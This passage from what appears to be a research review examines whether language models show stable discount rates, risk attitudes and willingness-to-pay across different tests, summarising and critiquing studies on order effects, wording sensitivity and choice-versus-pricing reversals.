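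The written reasoning did not always match the choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B's reasoning favored taking $14 today, but its answer was "later". In another, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, and its reasoning favored the immediate money in nearly the same terms both times. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat this one-dollar change as a sign of instability, but they ran the models at temperature zero, where even a perfectly stable chooser switches abruptly at some exact amount. The example is strange because the switch came at almost 20 times the immediate sum and the reasoning did not change with it.

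The search also assumes that a model switches only once as the later sum rises. If its answers go back and forth, the search settles on one of several switching points, and the k from that item depends on the path the search took. So these results give good reason to doubt that Qwen3-4B has a stable discount rate, but they do not measure how much its preference varies.

### Thirty models and one investment

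Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. They varied the order of the options, their labels (a and b, or x and y) and the description of the situation, for example whether the decision-maker was an individual, the head of a household or a committee. Most prompts also told the model to choose what was best for a stated time horizon, between one month and 50 years. Each model received 960 prompts.

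They did not estimate a discount rate from the answers, and the amounts would have made it difficult. A hyperbolic discounter prefers $100,000 in ten years to the smaller, earlier payment if k is below about 0.0015 per day, and prefers $300,000 if k is below about 0.015. At $500,000 the discounter waits whatever the value of k, because the sum is 25 times larger than the earlier payment and the delay only 20 times longer. A model with the questionnaire's k of 0.0016 and a person with a k of 0.013 would make the same choice as each other at each of the three amounts.

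The experiment is more informative about the effect of order. Without a stated horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time when it came second and 17% of the time when it came first. Its overall share of 55% therefore mostly reflects position rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the three versions of Qwen3-4B preferred the ten-year investment in both orders.

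GPT-5.4 was also sensitive to the amount, choosing the ten-year investment 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at the two higher amounts. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 81% to 100%. One would expect this pattern from hyperbolic discounters with a discount rate (k) near 0.0015, and Claude's k on the Kirby questionnaire was 0.0016. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since any k below 0.015 would produce the same choices at the two higher amounts.

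When the question states a time horizon, the choice tests comprehension, because an investment that pays in ten years can't help within a two-year horizon, however patient the model is. Qwen3-4B still chose it 82% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the same model, chose it about half the time for horizons of one to five years, but only because it picked whichever option came first. It chose the same option in both orders for at most 6% of pairs. Changing the amount or the labels made almost no difference.

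The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose the six-month investment at least 95% of the time for these horizons. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule of choosing the short-term option for any horizon under ten years. But with only two payment dates, a model that reasoned correctly would give the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became sensitive to order at horizons of 20 and 50 years, when both investments pay out in time, which is better evidence for a shortcut.

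### A longer delay for a smaller premium

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, described patience with a surface instead of a curve. They varied the delay and the premium, which is how much larger the later sum is in percentage terms, and fitted

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · delay + b₂ · premium)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The points where the probability is 50% form a straight line that gives the premium the model needs at each delay. For a hyperbolic chooser who can have the smaller sum today, the required premium is k times the delay. The line then starts at zero and its slope is k. With a k of 0.01, the chooser needs 30% more for 30 days and 60% more for 60 days.

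Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer delay, which no positive discount rate can describe. Tak and colleagues let the model reason before answering because models that did so followed the basic axioms of rational choice more closely. In the same study, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when choosing between gambles, so its difficulty seems to be with delay rather than with numbers in general. The larger Qwen3-8B needed higher premiums for longer delays, as expected, although it discounted little over short ones.

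Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 on the Kirby questionnaire, a median k of 0.018 in the search, and a line that slopes the wrong way here. The first two results came from short answers without reasoning, with the same persona, immediate sums and delays, so they differ because of the size of the later sums and the way the researchers summarised the choices. The third result could also differ because of the reasoning or different amounts.

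### Why models look patient on one test and impatient on another

The tests that produced the conflicting results differ in how long they asked models to wait and how much they offered in return.

| Test | Delay between the payments | Later sum divided by sooner sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | 1 to 36 months | 1.004 to 27 | GPT-4 above 100% a year |
| Ross and colleagues | 1 month to 50 years | 1 and upward | Steeper than people |
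| Mazeika and colleagues | 1 to 60 months | 0.5 to 30 | GPT-4o close to hyperbolic |
| Mráz and Shenk | 1 hour to 10 years | 1 to 100 | Average ratio of 2.67 |
| Kirby questionnaire | 7 to 186 days | 1.02 to 2.75 | k of 0.0016 to 0.0025 |
| Search for the switching point | 7 to 186 days | 1 to 20 | Median k of 0.018 and 0.057 |

Part of the conflict comes from the people in the comparison groups. GPT-4's rate of 119% a year makes $100 in 90 days worth about $82 today, which corresponds to a k of 0.0024. That is almost the same as Qwen3-4B's score on the Kirby questionnaire. A person who discounts at 30% a year, the top of the range that Goli and Singh cite, values the same payment at $94. A person with Kirby's k of 0.013 values it at $46. GPT-4 therefore looks impatient next to the first person and patient next to the second. (The conversion is approximate, because Goli and Singh's earlier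 payment came after a month, and a hyperbolic chooser discounts less between two future dates than from today.)

The range of delays also matters, because a hyperbolic chooser's yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. With a k of 0.0016, the rate is about 79% over one week and 21% over ten years. To distinguish this effect from a real change in k, researchers would have to question a model over a wide range of delays, as Mazeika and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

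The size of the sums is unlikely to explain why models do so well on the Kirby questionnaire. People usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and the questionnaire's sums are all below $90. If models shared this tendency, they should look less patient on the questionnaire than in tests with thousands of dollars. Mráz and Shenk's design is the best suited of those here to measuring the effect of size, because they multiplied both sums by the same factor. However, the average of 2.67 pools all eight scales.

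Mráz and Shenk always mentioned the immediate sum first, so an order effect could have distorted their measure of Qwen3-32B's patience. The model would seem too impatient if it favoured the first option, as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did for some horizons, and too patient if it favoured the second. Order is less likely to explain GPT-4's steep discounting, because Goli and Singh alternated the order of the options.

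Researchers also gave the models different roles. GPT-4 answered as a survey participant, Qwen3-32B as an adviser to a user it knew nothing about, and the models in the Kirby test as a person with average finances. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed this last role to a person in treatment for heroin addiction, k on the questionnaire rose by about 60% for both Qwen models. In the search, Qwen3-4B's median k rose from 0.018 to 0.033, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.057 to 0.002. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-8B wrote that waiting would help with recovery and chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original items.

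A simpler instruction can also change the answers. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's choices change between a prompt that stresses the present and one that stresses the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt stressed the future.

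None of these teams gave GPT-4 and a current model the same test, so the impatient results for GPT models from 2023 and 2024 don't establish that newer models are more patient. The apparent gain in patience also depends on the discount curve. GPT-5.4 always preferred $300,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months, which implies a discount rate below about 33% a year if it discounts exponentially. GPT-4, with a rate of 119% a year, would have taken the $20,000. But if both models discount hyperbolically, GPT-4, with a k of about 0.0024, would also wait for the $300,000.

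In every test in the table, the model chose between two payments. Even if its choices were consistent across the tests, they might not match the present value it would state if asked for one directly.

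## Risk attitude measured with several kinds of gamble and portfolio

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a stable attitude to financial risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 models five tests and concluded that each model has a "risk persona" that holds across tasks and amounts of money. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster found that twelve models were all risk-averse, but that the strength of their preferences changed with details that should not matter. The disagreement is mainly about formats rather than domains, because all the questions concerned money except those in two of the five tests, which ask about risk in general.

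### Five tests for 50 models

Ouyang and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. The five tests were:

- **Self-description.** The model says whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- **Self-rating.** The model rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- **A bet.** The model has $10 and decides how much to stake on a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. It loses the stake otherwise.
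- **A list of gambles.** The model picks one of six options, which range from a sure 28 to a coin flip for 2 or 70.
- **An investment.** The model divides $100 between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds, and answers with a score from 0 (no stocks) to 10 (all stocks).

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), the first version of the study, covered 30 models and used only self-description and a simpler bet, with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. That bet breaks even on average, so anyone even slightly cautious (γ above zero) should stake nothing. The newer bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so the size of the stake can show how cautious a model is. Average stakes ranged from nothing, for two Gemma 2 models, to $9.56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

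### Larger stakes and different tests

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the bet, the list and the investment with 10 and 100 times as much money. They ranked the models from most to least cautious at each level of stakes. Ranks at the original stakes explained 45% to 95% of the variation in ranks at the higher stakes, which corresponds to correlations of 0.67 to 0.97.

This is good evidence that models keep their rank when only the stakes change. The evidence is weakest for the investment test, where agreement was highest, because the answer is always a score from 0 to 10 and a model can answer 7 every time regardless of the endowment. In the bet, a model has to scale its answer up as the stakes rise, and there the ranks explained only about half of the variation.

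Ouyang and colleagues estimated whether a model's scores on the other tests matched how it described its own risk attitude. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving staked more on the bet, but their gambles and investments were not significantly riskier. Those that more often called themselves risk-averse chose safer gambles and investments, but did not stake significantly less. A model that always called itself risk-averse would score about 1.6 points lower on the investment than one that always called itself risk-neutral.

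These results are about direction. They show that self-described caution tends to go with caution elsewhere, at least on some tests, but they do not show that the same models are the most cautious on every test. The published averages make it possible to check this. Ranking all 50 models on each test gives these correlations:

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Bet and investment | 0.21 |
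| List of gambles and investment | 0.21 |
| Bet and list of gambles | −0.09 |

With 50 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.28 or below -0.28 about one time in twenty, so none of the three correlations is clearly different from zero. The models were no more consistent than people in the 2017 experiment with six tests, where correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

Some models' risk attitude differed widely between measures. Gemma 2 9B staked nothing on the bet but gave the stock fund 6.97 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked the most on average, but its average choice among the six gambles fell between the second and third safest. Gemma 2 2B always called itself risk-averse and rated its willingness to take risks at 7.

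Weak models and errors in the data may have lowered the correlations. Yi-6B-Chat's stakes had a standard deviation of $6.46, which is impossible for amounts between $0 and $10, so it must sometimes have staked more than it had. Two Llama 3.2 models have identical averages and standard deviations on three tests, which looks like a copying error.

### One model, three risk parameters

Ouyang and colleagues did not fit a common risk parameter, but the formula for constant relative risk aversion gives the γ that would produce each answer. For the investment, a standard approximation sets the share in stocks equal to their extra return divided by γ times their variance:

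share = (0.0908 − 0.0425) / (γ · 0.1793²) ≈ 1.5 / γ

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model from 2023, gave these answers:

| Test | Average answer | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | $5.65 of $10 | 0.12 |
| List of gambles | Between the fourth and fifth of six | 0.5 |
| Investment | 5.84 of 10 | 2.6 |

A chooser with a γ of 2.6 would stake only 23 cents on the bet.

These values assume that the model has no other money. If we assume instead that it has $1,000 elsewhere, all three values of γ rise and the largest is less than three times the smallest. But then the amount it stakes should hardly grow with the endowment. Someone with $1,000 elsewhere who stakes $5.65 out of $10 would stake about $11 out of $1,000. Mistral staked $587, so no single γ fits its answers across the different tests and endowments.

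An average can also be misleading when a model gives two very different answers. OpenAI's o1-preview staked $4.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.85. That is close to the maximum possible for stakes between $0 and $10 with that average, so nearly all of its stakes must have been close to $0 or $10. The wording of the bet may explain this. If "win two and a half times the amount" means a profit of that size, the bet gains money on average and a risk-neutral chooser stakes all $10. If it means the total payout, the bet loses money on average and the same chooser stakes nothing. If the model switched between these readings, its average stake of $4.10 would not be evidence of a mild dislike of risk, with a γ of about 0.17.

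### Reading token scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster used a method that does not depend on averages of written answers. Before a model produces a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where u is the score and τ is the temperature. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is the same as adding random noise to each score and choosing the token with the highest total:

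Uᵢ = uᵢ + τ·εᵢ

Here ε follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Economists call this a random utility model and have used it since the 1970s to infer people's utilities from their choices. With an open language model, a researcher can read the scores directly. At a temperature of 1, the model picks "A" over "B" 73% of the time if A's score is one point higher, and 95% of the time if it is three points higher.

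The proof holds for any set of scores, including those of a model that picks letters arbitrarily, so it can't show that a model has preferences. Scores are evidence of preferences only if they respond to return and risk in the same way from one question to the next.

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between pairs of portfolios, giving only the expected annual return and standard deviation of each. Returns ran from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The model had to answer with one letter. They read the preferences of seven open models from the models' scores and estimated those of five closed models from repeated answers. For most of the analysis, they presented each pair in both orders and corrected for position.

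### Six tests of rational choice

Before estimating a risk parameter, they tested whether the choices were orderly enough to have one. On each test, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | What a rational chooser does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers only with the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.00 to 0.84 |
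| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C after preferring A to B and B to C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

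The models almost never showed circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and all of them favoured the portfolio that was better on both return and risk. They did poorly on the two tests that leave the original portfolios unchanged. On the last test, a score of 0.12 means that adding a bad third option changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other by a factor of about fifteen.

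### Twelve risk-averse models

Buchanan and Foster then fitted this utility to each model's choices:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The risk parameter β is zero for a chooser who cares only about return and positive for one who avoids risk. Unlike γ, it depends on the units, so the two can't be compared. A second number, κ, converts utility into token scores and measures how sharply the model chooses.

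| Model | β | κ | Score with a third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.48 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
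| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

Every model was risk-averse, and β varied almost fourfold. The last column is harder to interpret because models with weak preferences score better on it. Llama 3.1 8B has a very low κ, so its odds change little even when its valuation of a portfolio changes a lot. Dividing the change in token scores by κ converts it into percentage points of return. By this rough calculation, the third option moved Gemma 4 by the equivalent of 1.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 4.2, although Gemma 4 had the worst score in that column and Llama 3.1 8B the best.

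### When a shift changes the choice

Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The riskier one returns 4 points more, and its σ² + μ² is higher by 580 (1,044 against 464), so a model should choose it if β is below 4/580, or 0.0069. Based on the table, Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 would choose the safer portfolio, GPT-4o would be almost indifferent, and the other eight would choose the riskier one.

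Llama 3.1 8B's preference here is very weak, and the estimates imply that it would pick the safer portfolio 51% of the time. But on average it also gives the option that comes first a score advantage of about 0.17. It picks the riskier portfolio 53% of the time when that portfolio comes first and 44% of the time when it comes second, so at temperature zero it would always pick the portfolio that came first.

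Gemma 4 would choose the riskier portfolio 89% of the time, which is odds of about eight to one. Its position bias is too small to reverse this preference, but a fifteenfold change in the odds towards the safer portfolio after adding a bad third option would reverse it.

The choice is much more stable when one option is worth clearly more to the model. Buchanan and Foster compare a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation to one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. The riskier portfolio is worth more at any β below 0.017, and all twelve models are below that threshold. Gemma 4's odds of choosing it are about 2,000 to one, and would still be above 100 to one after a fifteenfold drop.

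Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that position bias has no economic consequence, because it decides the answer only when the two portfolios are identical. Their appendix contradicts this, because the order of the portfolios also decided some of the choices between a higher return and a lower risk.

### Different wording and written reasoning

Changing the wording affected β itself. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open models the same portfolios with two other prompts, a compact list and a version with neutral synonyms such as "select" for "choose". Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact list and to 0.0058 with the synonyms. Ministral 3's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either prompt. Gemma 2's fell to 0.0065 with the compact list and 0.0051 with the synonyms. In the example with returns of 8% and 12%, all three models would switch from the safer portfolio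 to the riskier one. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

The models' ranking by caution also changed. Llama 3.1 8B was the second most cautious of the seven with the original prompt, the most cautious with the synonyms and the least cautious with the compact list. The standard error of its original estimate was only 0.0004, but that doesn't include variation from changes in wording.

Choosing different portfolios mattered far less. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their selected pairs with random ones, no open model's β changed by more than 12%. Their method also accurately recovered β from a model they had trained to have a known value. The differences between prompts therefore probably come from the models rather than the estimation.

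Four models also answered after writing out their reasoning. β fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. Position bias became stronger in all four, even after adjusting for their higher κ. All the other estimates come from one-letter answers given without reasoning first, so they provide little evidence about models that work through a problem at length.

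### Gambles described or shown as a history

Researchers can also show a gamble's past payoffs instead of stating its odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles in both forms. A gamble described as "70% chance of $100, 30% chance of $0" might also be shown as a list of 20 or 100 payoffs, for example 15 payments of $100 and five of $0. The paper compared the models' choices with those of 360 people and with a rule that always takes the higher average payoff.

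When shown histories, all of the leading models followed the average-payoff rule less closely and resembled people more. The change was moderate for models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, although it was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was very large for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat. People, by contrast, followed the rule more closely when they saw histories.

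The reasoning models may be more stable because they calculate each option's average payoff. A model that does this correctly and picks the higher average will be risk-neutral in either format. Its risk attitude is then consistent, but this may only show that the model treats the question as a mathematics problem.

The two formats are also not quite equivalent. A list of 20 payoffs drawn from a gamble with a 70% chance of winning contains exactly 14 wins only about 19% of the time. In the example with 15 wins, the average payoff in the history is $75, while the described gamble has an expected payoff of $70. A consistent chooser could therefore choose differently in the two formats if the other gamble were worth $72. This difference matters less with 100 payoffs, and it does not explain why conversational models changed so much more than reasoning models.

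### Where the two accounts conflict

Most of the findings are compatible because they concern different degrees of consistency. Ouyang and colleagues show that models mostly keep their rank when the stakes change within one test. Buchanan and Foster show that models remain risk-averse while β changes with the wording. The accounts conflict over whether a risk persona holds across tasks. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that it does, but their published averages count against this, at least for rank and the fitted parameter.

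GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B are among both the 50 models and the twelve that Buchanan and Foster tested. GPT-4o has a higher β than GPT-4o mini and was also more cautious on the bet, the list of gambles and, by a small margin, the investment. Gemma 2 9B has the highest β of the three and staked nothing on the bet, but it chose slightly bolder gambles than GPT-4o and put more into stocks than either GPT model. A developer could reasonably treat GPT-4o as more cautious with money than GPT-4o mini, but whether Gemma 2 9B is more cautious than both depends on the test.

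## Naming a value against choosing between options

The prices a language model gives are often inconsistent with its own comparisons between options. For flights, apartments and hotel rooms, this inconsistency rarely changes which option ranks higher. It looks more serious for gambles, because four recent models often chose the safer of two but priced the riskier one higher. Nobody appears to have published the same test for delayed payments.

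### Two questions about the same flight

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studies prices that models name on a user's behalf. In some recommendation systems, a user describes what they want in ordinary language, a model turns the description into numbers, and a program ranks the options by those numbers. The ranking is reliable only if the numbers are consistent with one another.

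One kind of question, an item query, describes a flight, apartment or hotel room and asks for the most the user would pay for it. The other, an offer-pair query, describes two items with their listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two. The answer is positive if the second offer is better and could cost more, and negative if it would have to cost less.

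Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for flight X and $340 for flight Y. If both flights have the same listed price, the model should also answer that Y could cost $40 more. If X costs $220 and Y costs $280, the user gains $80 from buying X and only $60 from buying Y, so Y would have to become $20 cheaper. In general,

change in Y's price = (value of Y − price of Y) − (value of X − price of X)

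This formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever item they buy. Economists call this quasi-linear utility.

Ford and colleagues also checked whether the offer-pair answers are consistent with one another. Suppose flights X, Y and M have the same listed price. If the model answers that M could cost $25 more than X, and that Y could cost $15 more than M, its direct comparison of X and Y should give $40. If it gives $60 instead, the answers are inconsistent by $20.

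The models had little information about each user. One description, for example, mentioned only that a low fare was the main priority and that a less convenient flight was acceptable. But uncertainty about the user does not excuse a mismatch between average answers. Suppose a model answers half the time as if the user values the flights at $300 and $340, and half the time as if the user values them at $400 and $460. The average values are $350 and $400, so the average direct answer about the difference should be $50.

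### Fitting one value to each item

The global test checks whether a single set of values could produce all of a model's average answers about one user. A computer searches for the values that come closest to producing those answers, and the root mean squared error measures the typical size of the remaining mismatch.

For example, if a model values X at $300 and Y at $340 but, when comparing them directly, values Y at $70 more than X, its answers are $30 apart. The best fit is $290 for X and $350 for Y, a difference of $60. Each of the three answers is then off by $10, which is the typical error. The fit spreads the contradiction over several answers, so the typical error is smaller than the gap between any two methods.

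Even a consistent model would show some error, because its answers vary from one query to the next. Ford and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much error this variation would cause. They measured how far each answer fell from its question's average, drew from these deviations at random and added the draws to the answers that the best-fitting values imply. This simulated a model with the same noise but one consistent set of values. They fitted new values to the simulated data, recorded the error and repeated the process 2,000 times. If the real error was larger than nearly all of the simulated errors, they rejected the hypothesis of a single set of values.

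### Six models and three domains

Ford and colleagues wrote three user descriptions for each domain, which gave nine tests per model. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, without seeing its earlier answers. The table gives the typical error after the best fit, in dollars and as a share of the average listed price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) |
|---|---|---|---|
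| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

Five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen failed four. Qwen's errors were among the largest, so its fewer failures don't mean it was more consistent. Its answers varied so much that the bootstrap could not always distinguish a contradiction from noise. For one apartment hunter, Qwen passed with a typical error of $67, while Claude failed with an error of $28.

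The hotel errors are much larger as a share of price, partly because the hotel test had only three rooms. The fit therefore used three values to match 23 answers, compared with 19 values to match 38 answers for flights. If the errors in both domains were unrelated and the same size, this difference would make the flight error about a quarter smaller than the hotel error, but the hotel errors were four to nine times as large as the flight errors.

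Some of the remaining gap may come from the assumption about money. Hotel prices went up to $1,000 a night, which may be more than a user would ever pay. Suppose a user would pay at most $100 for a basic room listed at $550, and at most $300 for a five-star room listed at $100. By the formula, the two offers become equally good when the price of the five-star room rises by $650, to $750. This is correct if the user has to take one of the rooms. A model that assumes the user can walk away might sensibly answer that the price could rise by only $200, and the test would count the $450 difference as a contradiction. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out fixed budgets.

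### How often the preferred offer changes

The next table compares the methods two at a time. It gives the share of comparisons in which the gap between their answers was too large to be noise, judged by a 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the share in which the stated values favoured one offer but the direct comparison clearly favoured the other.

| Model | Chain of offers against direct answer | Stated values against direct answer | Preferred offer reversed |
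|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 2.1% |

The preferred offer changed in 19 of the 288 comparisons between stated values and direct answers. Twelve of these reversals involved flights, six involved apartments and one involved hotels. Hotels had the fewest reversals despite having the largest errors, probably because one hotel offer was usually so much better that an error of $100 or $200 did not change which one was preferred. So which offer a model prefers is much more stable than the size of that preference, although Claude Opus 4.8 reversed on five of its 18 flight comparisons.

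Longer chains of offers increased the disagreement. Ford and colleagues took four changes in a single feature, such as a shorter flight or a larger apartment, and divided each into smaller steps. GPT-5.5's sum differed from its direct answer by 5.8% of the average price with two steps and by 11.6% with 16. For GPT-OSS, the gap grew from 8.3% to 36.2%. A small bias in each answer, such as rounding up to a multiple of $5, would add up over more steps. Four examples are too few to establish how fast the error grows in general.

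The experiment has other limits as a test of a model's preferences. The models judged what a described person would pay, and none of the goods involved risk or delay. Each kind of question had only one wording, so other wordings might give larger or smaller gaps. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and people might contradict themselves just as often. Both kinds of question also require a numerical answer, so the model never directly picks one of two offers, although its answer about an offer pair implies a choice.

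### Inferring a price from choices

A researcher can also work out willingness to pay without asking the model for any number. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel for a user. The rooms differed in price, floor, view, minibar, cancellation terms, access to the hotel club and whether they came with a smartphone. After 240 choices, they fitted a logistic model that gives each feature a weight, and divided that weight by the weight on price:

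willingness to pay = weight on the feature / weight on one dollar of price

If club access has a weight of 1 and each Hong Kong dollar off the price has a weight of 0.002, the model's choices imply a value of HK$500 for club access.

Unlike asking for a price, this method does not require the model to produce an accurate dollar figure or the researcher to assume that two kinds of stated number share a scale. The price instead depends on the fitted formula and on whether the model's choices follow the features at all. Several smaller models failed the second condition, for example by always picking the first room or seeming to prefer higher prices.

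Even for larger models, the inferred prices depended on the order in which Reusens and colleagues presented the two rooms in each pair. In one order, the estimated value of a harbour view was HK$511 for Llama 3.3 70B and HK$116 for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o's estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Swapping the rooms changed the estimates to HK$193 for Llama and HK$365 for GPT-4o, reversing the two models' ranking. The estimates for club access changed less, and Llama's was the highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro's the lowest in both orders.

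The length of a description also affected the values the models gave. Llama's value for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864 when the prompt no longer mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. That drop may be reasonable, because a club with breakfast is worth more than one without. Adding boats of famous people and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models, which is harder to justify.

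The calculation becomes unreliable when price hardly affects the choice. When Gemini was told that an employer was paying for everything, its choices implied a value of HK$92,562 a night for club access, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Dividing by a price weight close to zero produces a huge number even if the weight on club access has not changed. Some risk and patience estimates have the same weakness because they also divide one fitted weight by another.

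*PriceBench* applies the same approach to bookings by 28 models. Neither *PriceBench* nor the hotel experiment checks whether a model would state the price that its choices imply. The hotel experiment and the one by Ford and colleagues both tested Llama 3.3 70B, but the rooms differed too much to compare the results.

### Choosing and pricing gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) came close to a direct comparison for gambles in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, for the certainty equivalents of gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. They also had the model make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, each time keeping the chosen gamble and replacing the other with a random one. The model keeps gambles it prefers for longer, so how often a gamble appears shows how strongly the model prefers it.

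The two methods gave very different results, with much finer gradations in the choice-based one. This difference does not prove that the model was inconsistent. If a chooser values one gamble at $50 and another at $60, the second certainty equivalent is only 20% higher, but the chooser might still pick the second gamble nine times out of ten. A fair comparison would check whether both methods rank the gambles in the same order.

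The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) reports a test of whether models rank gambles in the same order when choosing as when pricing. It adapts the classic experiments on preference reversal in people to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models faced 28 pairs of gambles, each pairing a likely modest prize with an unlikely larger one. In separate sessions, they chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. They answered each question ten times, with reasoning set to its lowest and highest levels.

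A reversal between choosing and pricing can change the sign of the estimated risk-aversion parameter, γ. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 both average $8. Under constant relative risk aversion, choosing the first gamble implies that γ is above zero, while pricing the second higher implies that it is below zero.

The post measures how often a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of cases. The averages over the four models were:

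| Disagreement | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 48.4% | 30.7% |

Random answers would also give a total near 50%, but they would split equally between the first two rows, so the difference between those rows is better evidence. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher, and at the highest setting about 20 points more often. They seldom contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better than the other, so they could compare gambles in easy cases.

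These averages do not prove that the models lacked a stable preference. A model that chose the safer gamble 82% of the time and priced it higher 52.5% of the time would produce exactly the figures for the lowest setting. Both percentages are above half, so this model would pass the mildest test O'Donoghue and colleagues set for a stable preference with noisy answers. Ten answers per question are too few to apply that test reliably to each pair of gambles.

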